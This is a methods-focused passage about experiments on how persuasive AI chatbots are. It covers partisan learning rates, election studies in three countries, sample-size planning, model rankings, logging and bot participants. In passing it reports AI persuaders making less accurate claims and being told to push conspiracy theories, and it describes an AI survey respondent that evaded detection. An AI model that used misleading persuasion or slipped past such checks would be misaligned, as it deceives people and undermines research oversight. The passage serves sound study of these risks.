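Suppose a chatbot correctly states that a figure is 10. Beforehand, group A guessed 14 on average and group B guessed 40. Both groups learn at a rate of 0.5, so each closes half of its perception gap. A moves 2 points and B moves 15. B moves more only because its guesses started further from the correct figure, but judging by the shifts alone would make its members seem far more open to persuasion.

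Researchers usually compare groups by adding an interaction to the regression:

updating = a + τ × treatment + γ × party + δ × (treatment × party) + error

Here "party" is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The average change in A's control group is a, and γ is the average change in B's control group minus a. The treatment effect in A is τ, and δ is the treatment effect in B minus τ. If the control groups don't change, τ is −2 and δ is −13. δ correctly measures the difference between the two treatment effects in points, but it doesn't show whether the groups learn at different rates.

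To find that out, researchers have to let the treatment effect depend on the perception gap as well as on party. This extends the learning-rate regression:

updating = b0 + b1 × (treatment × gap) + b2 × treatment + b3 × gap + b4 × party + b5 × (treatment × party) + b6 × (gap × party) + b7 × (treatment × gap × party) + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b1 | Group A's learning rate |
| b7 | Group B's learning rate minus group A's |
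| b2 | Any shift that the message causes in A whatever a person's gap |
| b5 | How much that shift differs in B |
| b0 and b4 | The average change among A's control participants with no gap, and how much it differs in B |
| b3 and b6 | The share of the gap that A's control group closes, and how much it differs in B |

In the example, b1 is 0.5, while b2, b5 and b7 are zero. Adding the gap only as a control variable (the b3 term) would leave the coefficient on treatment × party at about −13, because the equation would still have no term that lets the message's effect vary with the size of the gap.

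The regression also needs the two groups' priors to overlap. If everyone in A guessed 14 and everyone in B guessed 40, no calculation could separate the effect of party from the effect of the prior. For attitudes, which have no stated figure, researchers can use the first rating in place of the gap. They then compare, for example, Democrats and Republicans who both started at 40. These people may be unusual for their party, so the comparison may not describe typical partisans.

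### Why the groups might differ

Researchers randomize who talks to the chatbot, but not which party participants belong to. Republicans and Democrats also differ in age, religion, where they live and how much they trust AI. The interaction between treatment and party therefore describes how the effect differs between the two groups, without showing that political identity causes the difference. Controlling for age addresses this only if the regression also includes an interaction between treatment and age, and even then the groups may differ in unmeasured ways.

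Different **priors** are the first explanation to check, using the regression above.

**Limited room on the scale** can produce a similar pattern. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump AI rated themselves 2.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to a pro-Harris AI. The difference was 4.0 points among people who had started below 100, the top of the scale, and 0.8 among those who had started at 100. For Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the corresponding differences were 5.2 and 0.5 points. More than half of the participants started at 100, so a group with more committed voters would appear harder to mobilise.

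The groups may also trust the source to different degrees. Suppose two people follow Bayes' rule, are equally unsure of their priors and are both 30 points from the stated figure. The person who expects the source's errors to be about as large as their own uncertainty (10 points each) moves 15 points, while the person who expects errors twice as large moves only 6. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) add that it can be rational to discard information very far from one's prior, because it seems implausible. A small shift is therefore weak evidence of bias unless researchers know how far the person should have moved.

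The fourth explanation is **motivated reasoning**. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs, defines it as weighing evidence to serve a goal other than forming an accurate belief. Reasoning is politically motivated when that goal is to agree with one's own political side. For example, someone might think a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and then read evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, their odds should double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. But if they would rather the claim were false, they might decide that the evidence proves nothing and stay at 20 percent.

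The survey would record the same 20 percent from someone who sincerely distrusted the source. Measuring trust beforehand helps only partly, because people may distrust a source when they dislike its conclusions. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that earlier studies have not yet done this properly.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose varying the order in which people receive information. Under Bayes' rule, the final belief is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first, because multiplying the odds by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as by 3 and then by 2. But if learning that their party opposes a measure makes people read later arguments with more hostility, the order will matter. In one study, Little and Nunnari randomised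 which party's real endorsements of ballot propositions people saw, and when.

A chatbot study could reveal a party's position to a random half of participants before the conversation and to the rest afterwards. People may give more weight to whatever they read last, so researchers should check whether the order matters more for a position from a participant's own party than for one from a neutral organisation.

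### When people answer for their party

Some partisans give the answer that suits their side even though they believe something else. Researchers call this expressive answering. Like a demand effect, it cancels out if it changes answers equally in the treatment and control groups. It is a bigger problem when loyal partisans give the same answer whatever they have heard. A Republican who always rates a Democratic president's economic record at 0 will do so in either group, so the measured effect on that person will be zero even if the chatbot changed their mind.

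For factual questions, researchers can offer a random half of participants money for correct answers. In this invented example, a chatbot accurately argues that unemployment fell under a Democratic president:

| | Shift without payment | Shift with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8 | 8 |
| Republicans | 3 | 7 |

Payment shrinks the difference between the parties from 5 points to 1. As many as 4 of the 5 points may therefore reflect what people were willing to say rather than what they believed, unless the payment led Republicans to look up the answer.

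For attitudes, real donations are the nearest substitute, but the cause has to be one that partisans want to signal about. The donations to Save the Children that Hackenburg and colleagues measured reveal little about party loyalty. Donations to groups on either side of the immigration debate would be a better test.

### Do partisans update in parallel?

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) used a series of randomised trials to argue that persuasive information moves people on both political sides in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. In one trial, people read an opinion article in favour of a flat tax. Coppock found that backfire, in which people move away from the information, is rare or non-existent. The two sides can still disagree as much as before. In an example Coppock gave the Yale Alumni Magazine, evidence that free school lunches reduce dropout makes both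 supporters and opponents view the lunches more favourably, but the gap between them stays the same.

Parallel shifts don't always mean equal learning. If groups A and B in the opening example both moved 5 points, A would overshoot the true figure and B would close only a sixth of its gap. Coppock's pattern is easier to interpret for attitudes, where an argument pushes everyone in one direction without giving a correct number. The pattern also concerns responses to information, and people may react differently to a cue about which side a message comes from.

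Studies that compare people with a Bayesian benchmark find them closer to it than the strongest accounts of motivated reasoning would suggest. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, measured each input to Bayes' rule and concluded that people learn political facts as "cautious Bayesians", who update in the right direction but less than the rule implies. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who reasoned more analytically ended up closer to the unbiased benchmark, contrary to some accounts in which skilled reasoners are the most biased because they are better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome evidence.

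This evidence makes it unlikely that partisans simply ignore unwelcome information or move in the opposite direction, but it doesn't rule out smaller biases. Two groups could shift by the same amount even if motivated reasoning weakens the response in one of them, because that group may also trust the information more or start with beliefs further from it. Comparing the size of the shifts is therefore not enough to tell whether the groups reason in the same way or one is more biased.

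### Election experiments in three countries

Lin and colleagues ran the largest set of AI experiments on candidate choice. Before the 2024 US election, they had people rate their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). Participants chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained their views. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI that favoured one candidate and could search the internet. Afterwards, they rated their preference again.

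The researchers repeated the design before the 2025 elections in Canada, with Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. These experiments also tested AIs that had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. The table gives the gap between the two AIs' effects when they could use facts:

| | Participants | Gap between the two AIs in points (95% confidence interval) | Change in the gap per standard deviation of initial preference |
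|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 0.8 (0.04 to 1.5) |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.7) |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.1 (−1.3 to 5.6) |

(The Canadian and Polish participants include people who met the other versions of the AI.)

In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points towards Carney and the pro-Poilievre AI moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre, which together make up the gap. In Poland, each AI moved people about 5.2 points towards its candidate. When the AIs argued without facts and evidence, the gap fell to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. The AIs also changed how people said they would vote. Compared with the opposing AI, the pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 2.2. The corresponding increases were 8.4 for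 Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre, 9.5 for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki.

#### Effects by initial preference

The last column of the table gives the interaction. Higher ratings meant support for the more conservative candidate in each country, so a positive number means the two AIs' effects differed more among conservative-leaning people. In the United States, the difference was 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation more pro-Trump than average and 2.1 points for someone one standard deviation more pro-Harris.

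Lin and colleagues report that the AIs changed candidate preferences mostly among supporters of the candidate the AI opposed, who had the most room to move. The US interaction therefore suggests that Trump supporters moved somewhat further towards Harris than Harris supporters moved towards Trump. But this doesn't show that Trump supporters are more persuadable, because the two groups responded to different arguments about different candidates.

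An apparent backfire in Poland has a similar weakness. Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to a pro-Nawrocki AI that avoided facts. This result compares ratings before and after the conversation in a group selected for rating Nawrocki highly, so regression to the mean would lower their ratings even if the AI had no effect.

In a smaller experiment, about 500 people rated a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs on a scale from 0 to 100. Among strong opponents, who rated it below 20, an AI arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control chat. Among strong supporters, who rated it above 80, an AI arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points. Both groups had at least 80 points of room to move in the direction the AI argued, so the limits of the scale can't explain the difference. But chance might explain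 much of it, because the standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the 9.3-point difference that runs from about zero to 18.6.

#### The accuracy of each side's claims

The AIs supporting conservative candidates made less accurate statements in all three countries. On a 0–100 accuracy scale, the pro-Trump AI's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI's, and the differences were 4.7 points in Canada and 6.3 in Poland. The researchers' regression implies that the US difference fell from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 by the fourth. When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models reply to the opening texts of 400 US participants, they found a similar difference between pro-Trump and pro-Harris replies.

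An AI model from Perplexity did the scoring, and it could itself have been biased. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose own ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other. The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge the model's assessments of 80 AI statements, and on average the participants agreed with all 80 assessments.

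These checks make it unlikely that political bias in the scoring produced the whole difference, but the scores don't measure the share of false claims. One passage praising Harris's transparency scored 0 largely because it was subjective and one-sided, so a low score can mean that an AI relied on praise instead of checkable facts.

The imbalance matters for comparing voters as well as for judging the AIs, because Trump supporters who talked with the opposing AI heard more accurate claims than Harris supporters who did. To compare the two groups, researchers would need to give both the same message, preferably on an issue where both start near the middle of the scale.

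### When people think the chatbot is against them

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, but they can randomly assign what people learn about a chatbot's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this before conversations about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Participants first saw one of four screens:

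| Screen before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| General warning that AI can be biased | Similar to no information |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same warning, plus its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 |

In the strongest version, Democrats read about Sam Altman's donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw the two men together, while Republicans read about donations to Democrats and saw Altman with Nancy Pelosi. All the information was true. This version reduced persuasion by 28 percent (confidence interval 16 to 40 percent), and the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4 percent to 22.1 percent. The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23 percent.

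The percentages depend on how much agreement would have fallen without any persuasion, which the experiment didn't measure. It selected only people who held a misconception, so some regression to the mean is likely. If 0.2 points of each fall would have happened anyway, the strongest warning removed 0.34 of the 1.00 points due to persuasion, or 34 percent.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they simply dismissed the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. But reading that a source is slanted also gives people a legitimate reason to question its claims. If party loyalty caused the resistance, we might expect the strongest partisans to react most, or people to resist more when the misconception matched their party's position. The researchers found no significant difference in either case.

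The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans (p = 0.40), although the estimate was larger among Democrats. Even without it, more Republicans than Democrats thought that ChatGPT was biased against them, so Republicans may have learned less from the warning.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but the paper's supplement says that US participants read that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned about its instructions only in the debrief. The persuasive effect might be smaller among voters who knew that a campaign had built the chatbot.

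### No significant difference doesn't mean no difference

Walter writes that the chatbot arguing for a middle position on Ukraine was equally effective for liberals and conservatives. The published regression doesn't test this, because it has no treatment × ideology term. Its ideology term (0.035 scale points, p = 0.60) is the difference between liberals and conservatives in how far their answers moved, averaged over the persuasive and control chatbots. The gap between the two groups' average positions shrank by 15 percent after the persuasive conversations, but this could have happened whether both groups moved or only one did.

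Even a proper interaction test can miss a real difference. In Canada, the interaction with initial preference wasn't significant. The estimate implies that effects differ by 2.2 points between people one standard deviation above and below the average initial preference, with an interval from −3.0 to 7.4. The data are compatible with equal effects, but also with a difference almost three quarters as large as the average effect of 10 points. The US difference was smaller, at 1.5 points, but it was significant because its interval was much narrower, from 0.1 to 3.0.

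To show that two effects are practically equal, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 4 points in either direction, the US result would pass, even though the difference is statistically significant, and the Canadian result would fail. These tests usually need a much larger sample than measuring the average effect does.

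Checking which groups have significant effects doesn't show whether the effects differ between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants in 14 ways, by characteristics such as demographics and politics, which gave 49 subgroups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. It may still have had an advantage in the other four, because an effect of the same size can be significant in a large group but not in a small one.

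The more relevant test is whether the AI's advantage varied between groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran it for 14 characteristics. If none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false finding about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/14, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. All results up to the last one that passes count as significant, which limits the expected share of false findings among them to 5 percent.

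Only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue detectably changed the AI's lead over the humans. The lead was 7.0 points among people at the lower end of the knowledge scale and 5.4 among those at the upper end. Political differences did not detectably change it. This is weak evidence about whether one side was easier to persuade overall, since a group could respond more strongly to both the AI and the humans without changing the difference between them.

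Corrections for multiple testing depend on which tests researchers count. At a reviewer's request, Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple tests in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, using a method that estimates how many of the tests have no real effect behind them. The correction lowered the p-value for the US interaction with initial preference from 0.038 to 0.022, making the result look stronger. This is possibly because the 42 tests included robustness checks that repeated the main analyses, which added small p-values for the same effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method never lowers a p-value.

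Without preregistration, readers don't know how many comparisons the researchers tried, and no correction can fix that. Researchers who can split the sample at age 30, 40 or 50, and choose among several outcomes, will often find a group that seems unusually persuadable. A useful preregistration, written before the researchers see the data, names the groups, cut-off points, outcome and interaction term they will test.

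Exploratory searches can still suggest what to test next. Lin and colleagues used a machine-learning method to search for characteristics that predicted larger effects. The most important in Canada was trust in AI, with larger effects among people who trusted it more. In Poland it was age, with smaller effects among older people. An evaluator could preregister both patterns as predictions for a new election, using the same age groups and the same question about trust.

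## Deciding how many people, issues and messages to include

Several of the party comparisons above were too imprecise to show whether a real difference existed. Researchers can avoid this by working out in advance how many people a study needs. When they study an AI system, they also have to decide how many issues it should argue about, because a result for one policy may not hold for another.

### How many people

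The power of a study is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as the researchers assume. The usual target is 80 percent power with a 5 percent significance test. An estimate passes that test if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, so for 80 percent of them to pass, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. For two groups of equal size, this gives

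people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points and an effect of 3 points, a study needs 2 × 7.84 × (25/3)², or about 1,090, people per group. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

Adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two ratings. A correlation of 0.8 reduces that number from 1,090 to about 390. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Covariate Adjustment* advises collecting baseline data before assigning people to groups.

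Haaland and colleagues recommend that information provision experiments have at least 80 percent power to detect 0.15 standard deviations, which takes about 700 people per group without a first rating. If 30 percent are likely to drop out before a follow-up, they recommend starting with 1,000. But that number is enough only if the effect is still 0.15 standard deviations at follow-up, and most effects fade. If 40 percent of a 3-point effect remains, the follow-up has to detect 1.2 points:

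| Aim | Correlation with first rating | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 3 points immediately | Not used | 1,090 |
| Detect 3 points immediately | 0.8 | 390 |
| Detect 1.2 points at follow-up | 0.8 | 2,450 returning, so 3,500 at the start |
| Detect 1.2 points at follow-up | 0.6 | 4,360 returning, so 6,230 at the start |

(The starting numbers assume that 70 percent return.)

The third row keeps the correlation at 0.8, which is probably too optimistic. People's opinions change for many reasons over several months, so the first rating will usually predict the follow-up rating less well than it predicts a rating ten minutes later.

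### Differences between parties need far more

Suppose a study has N people, half in each party, and half of each party is in the treatment group. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, the standard error of the average treatment effect is 2σ/√N. The difference between the parties' effects compares four groups of N/4 people, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

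The example with 390 people per group has about 780 people in total. To detect a difference in effects between two parties, the study would need about 3,100 people if the effects were 4.5 points in one party and 1.5 in the other, and about 12,500 if they were 3.75 and 2.25. If one party makes up only a fifth of the sample, the last two totals rise by more than half.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows that a study with 80 percent power to detect the average effect has only 10 percent power to detect a difference in effects half that size. Significant results overstate the true difference more than threefold on average, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

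The sixteenfold rule holds only if the difference is half the average effect. If a chatbot moves one party by 6 points and the other not at all, the difference is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting the average. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives sample sizes for 12 such patterns.

### Why one issue isn't enough

A chatbot writes new arguments in every conversation, and they may be much more persuasive on housing than on defence. A study of one issue can measure the chatbot's effect on that issue precisely and still give a poor idea of how persuasive it is in general.

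Random-effects models allow for this. They assume that each issue has its own true effect, and that these effects vary around an average. The researchers estimate the average and how widely the effects vary. If a is the standard error that comes from sampling people, d is the standard deviation of the true effects across issues and k is the number of issues, then

standard error of the average effect = √(a² + d²/k)

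In this invented example, the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points across issues, and the researchers divide participants evenly among the issues:

| Issues | People per group in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 400 | 1.2 |

Recruiting a hundred times as many people barely helps, while spreading the original 400 over ten issues cuts the standard error by more than half. (A campaign that cares about only one referendum can ignore the other issues.)

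The formula assumes that the issues are a random sample, so it matters how researchers choose them. For most of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues combined topics from the polling company YouGov with policy positions that GPT-4o generated in 15 areas of British politics, half of them liberal-leaning and half conservative-leaning. After removing unclear or irrelevant items by hand, they had 697 positions. This method leaves little room to pick issues on which an AI does well, although it doesn't produce a random sample of British politics.

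The same reasoning applies to messages. In a chatbot study, each participant has a separate conversation, so the ordinary standard error already includes variation between conversations. But if 500 people read the same AI-written text, the study has tested only one text, and the same model might write a more or less persuasive one next time. It's better to generate 50 texts, show each to ten people and treat the text as a random effect. Small changes to a prompt can also alter what a model writes, which is partly why Hackenburg and colleagues randomised eight persuasion strategies.

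### Ranking seven models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans from Prolific. Both experiments covered two policies: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The control group mostly watched an unrelated 30-second video. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted into a yes-or-no measure of support, so the effects below are percentage-point shifts towards the chatbot's side.

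The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. The chatbots argued for the tuition policy or against the higher minimum wage:

| Model | Tuition (95% confidence interval) | Minimum wage (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (19.8 to 25.1) | 15.9 (13.6 to 18.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (18.4 to 23.3) | 14.1 (11.8 to 16.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (16.4 to 21.6) | 11.7 (9.5 to 13.9) |
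| Grok 4 | 18.8 (16.2 to 21.4) | 12.7 (10.6 to 14.8) |

Claude came first on both issues, but no model led the next one down by more than 2 points. Judging from the standard errors, detecting a 2-point gap on one issue would take roughly 3,500 to 5,000 people per model, and the experiment had about 1,000. That was enough to show that the models persuaded people more than a 43-second campaign video on tuition, which moved people 13.5 points. However, participants could chat for up to 500 seconds, so the comparison doesn't hold time constant.

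New models came out soon afterwards, so Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people. This time, the chatbot argued against whatever view the participant already held. That produced four combinations of issue and side, which the researchers pooled with a random-effects model. They also randomly assigned a plain instruction to persuade or the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues:

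| Model | Overall effect (95% confidence interval) | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (8.7 to 28.6) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (9.9 to 21.3) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (6.5 to 23.0) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (5.9 to 17.8) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall intervals are wide because the effects varied widely between the four combinations. Claude moved people 31.4 points when it argued for the tuition policy and 7.1 when it argued against it. Chen and colleagues had preregistered a fixed-effect model, which assumes that each AI model has a single true effect on every issue. The fixed-effect model would have given Claude a standard error of about 1.1 points instead of 5.1. The random-effects model is better suited to a claim about Claude in general, though four combinations are too few to estimate the variation between issues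 reliably.

However, these intervals make the ranking look more uncertain than it is. All four models were most persuasive when arguing for the tuition policy and least persuasive when arguing against it. Comparing the models within each combination removes that shared variation. Claude's lead over Grok in the four combinations was 2.2, 12.3, 6.0 and 6.8 points, an average of 6.8. If we treat the four combinations as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average is about 0.2 to 13.5. Claude's average lead over GPT-5 was 2.9 points, with an interval of about −4.2 to 10.1.

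Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, with Claude generally first and Grok last. The data are enough to rank Claude above Grok, but not to determine the order of Claude and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain prompt and the smallest with the facts-and-evidence prompt. On the original five-point scale, Claude and GPT-5 were almost level overall (0.58 and 0.56 scale points), and Claude came third when the models argued for the higher minimum wage.

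The experiments also don't give a single ranking of all seven models, because only Grok 4 was in both and the second experiment used a different rule for choosing sides. To rank models reliably, researchers should test them at the same time on the same large set of issues, with several prompts, and report the differences between models with confidence intervals.

### What to fix in advance and what to log

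A preregistration should name the models, issues, prompts, main outcome and method of pooling. Chen and colleagues changed their pooling method, but because they had preregistered the original one and disclosed the change, readers can judge how much it matters. During the experiment, researchers need to keep a record of what the AI did, since the company behind a model may change or withdraw it:

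| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | GPT-4o's August 2024 version moved people 8.6 points and its March 2025 version 11.8, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. |
| Full instructions | GPT-5's effect was only slightly more than half as large with the facts-and-evidence prompt as with the plain one. |
| Refusals | Claude refused to persuade in one conversation in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it had instructions to promote. |
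| Transcripts | A technical fault lost GPT-4.1's conversations in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, so nobody can check what it wrote. |
| Accuracy of claims, and how researchers checked it | The more persuasive version of GPT-4o also made a larger share of inaccurate claims. |
| Exclusions and dropouts in each group | Different losses can create or hide an effect. |

Researchers who use an AI model to check claims should also record that model's version and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their automated checks with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy.

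Researchers should also record faults in the survey itself. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, an error replaced the campaign video about the minimum wage with a blank page. They moved the people who saw the blank page into the control group and estimated the video's effect from an earlier study, reweighting its sample to resemble the new one.

### Don't exclude people for what they did in the chat

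Dropping participants who wrote only a few words to the chatbot, or whose chatbot refused to argue, can create the same false effects as differential attrition, because the treatment can influence how much people write and whether the chatbot refuses. For example, people who don't care about politics may write very little in a treatment chat about housing but plenty in a control chat about dogs. Even if researchers apply the same 20-word minimum to both groups, it will then remove many of these people from the treatment group and none from the control group. If they also support the policy less than other people do, the chatbot will appear to have raised support even if it persuaded nobody.

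Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this bias can be of any size and in either direction. Of the 75 experiments they reviewed from three leading political science journals, about a quarter dropped people using criteria that the treatment could have affected. Nearly a third controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected, which causes the same problem. In a chatbot study, controlling for the number of messages a person wrote would be an example.

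The bias also makes it hard to learn which arguments worked. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, people changed their views more in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, such as by signing a petition. But a chatbot may suggest a petition only once someone already agrees, and Chen and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal.

Researchers can instead screen people before assigning them to groups. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a short writing test, and only 1.7 to 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after assignment. The main analysis should then include everyone who gave a final rating, even those whose chatbot refused.

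### When participants are bots or use AI

Online panels pay people to complete surveys, so some of them have a reason to automate the work. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent and concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person (abstract in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings exaggerate the threat and conflate separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

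Estimates of how many survey responses contain AI text vary between panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool it used.

Other suspicious answers come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for the money. Genuine participants may also use AI to write their open-ended answers, a practice Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. In a persuasion experiment, someone who pastes the chatbot's messages into another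 AI and copies back the reply may hardly have read the arguments.

Fake participants can bias the result in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. If a chatbot moves real people 10 points and 16 percent of the sample are bots that never change their answers, the measured effect is 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 points. If the bots instead move 30 points because they agree with whatever the chatbot argues, the measured effect is 0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 30 = 13.2 points.

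Haaland and colleagues recommend starting the survey with a picture test that is hard for computers, and including several attention checks and at least two open-ended questions, because bots may give identical or nonsensical answers to open-ended questions. These precautions are weaker against an AI that writes sensible answers, and Westwood's AI respondent evaded detection, so researchers should compare results across panels where they can. They should exclude people only on the basis of checks made before random assignment. Chat replies come after assignment, so researchers shouldn't exclude people whose replies look AI-written, but they can report how common such replies were in each group.

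## Testing behaviour and everyday use

Most of the experiments so far measured what people said a few minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. Campaigns, charities and companies usually care about what people do, and outside a survey nobody has to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Some researchers have therefore given participants choices that required them to give something up, and one team has tested covert persuasion in a chatbot that people used for their own purposes.

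### Why economists add choices with real costs

People can exaggerate a change of opinion on a slider without losing anything, so economists often add a choice that requires participants to give up money, effort or privacy, such as a donation, a petition signature or a purchase. The married men in Riyadh, for example, had to give up a gift card to sign their wives up for the job-matching app.

Effects on behaviour are often smaller than effects on beliefs, because a change of mind may not be enough to outweigh the effort of acting. Suppose people sign a petition only if their support for it is at least 80 out of 100. A conversation that raises everyone's support by 10 points then produces new signatures only from people who started between 70 and 80. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still doesn't sign. If 8 percent of people start in that 70 to 80 range, signing rises by 8 percentage points.

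A chatbot can also get people to act without changing their opinions. If it lowers the threshold for signing from 80 to 70 by making signing seem easier or more urgent, the same 8 percent will sign. A study that measures only attitudes would record no effect.

Behavioural outcomes usually need larger samples. Detecting a 5-percentage-point increase from a signing rate of about 50 percent takes roughly 1,570 people per group. Researchers can rarely reduce that number by measuring the behaviour beforehand, because people haven't yet had the chance to sign.

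### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in the last of their 2026 experiments with human persuaders. In it, 2,888 participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

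Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence (95 percent confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average.

Politeness is a less convincing explanation when it costs people a fifth of their bonus. But the bonus was small and came from the researchers, so people may have parted with it more easily than with their own savings. The canvassers might also do better face to face.

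By the follow-up about four and a half months later, the AI's lead over the canvassers in donations from a new £1 had shrunk to 1.4 pence, which could be due to chance (−2.2 to 5.0). The fading of the effect matters less here than for opinions because the charity keeps the first donation, but it would matter a great deal to a charity that wanted monthly payments.

### Attitudes and actions can respond to different messages

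*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the conversations that change attitudes most also get the most people to act. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a petition website and agree to receive updates. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

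The first experiment, with 8,000 responses, measured four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Cost to the participant | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Name and email address | +12.8 percentage points |
| Leaving the money raised with the petition's sponsor instead of switching to another charity | None | +11.3 percentage points |
| Donating part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | Money | +4.9 percent of the bonus, or about 8p |
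| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for the sponsor | Effort | +2.3 clicks |

The effects on giving money and making an effort look modest compared with the effect on signing, although they are measured in different units. The effect on clicking depended partly on one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant without it.

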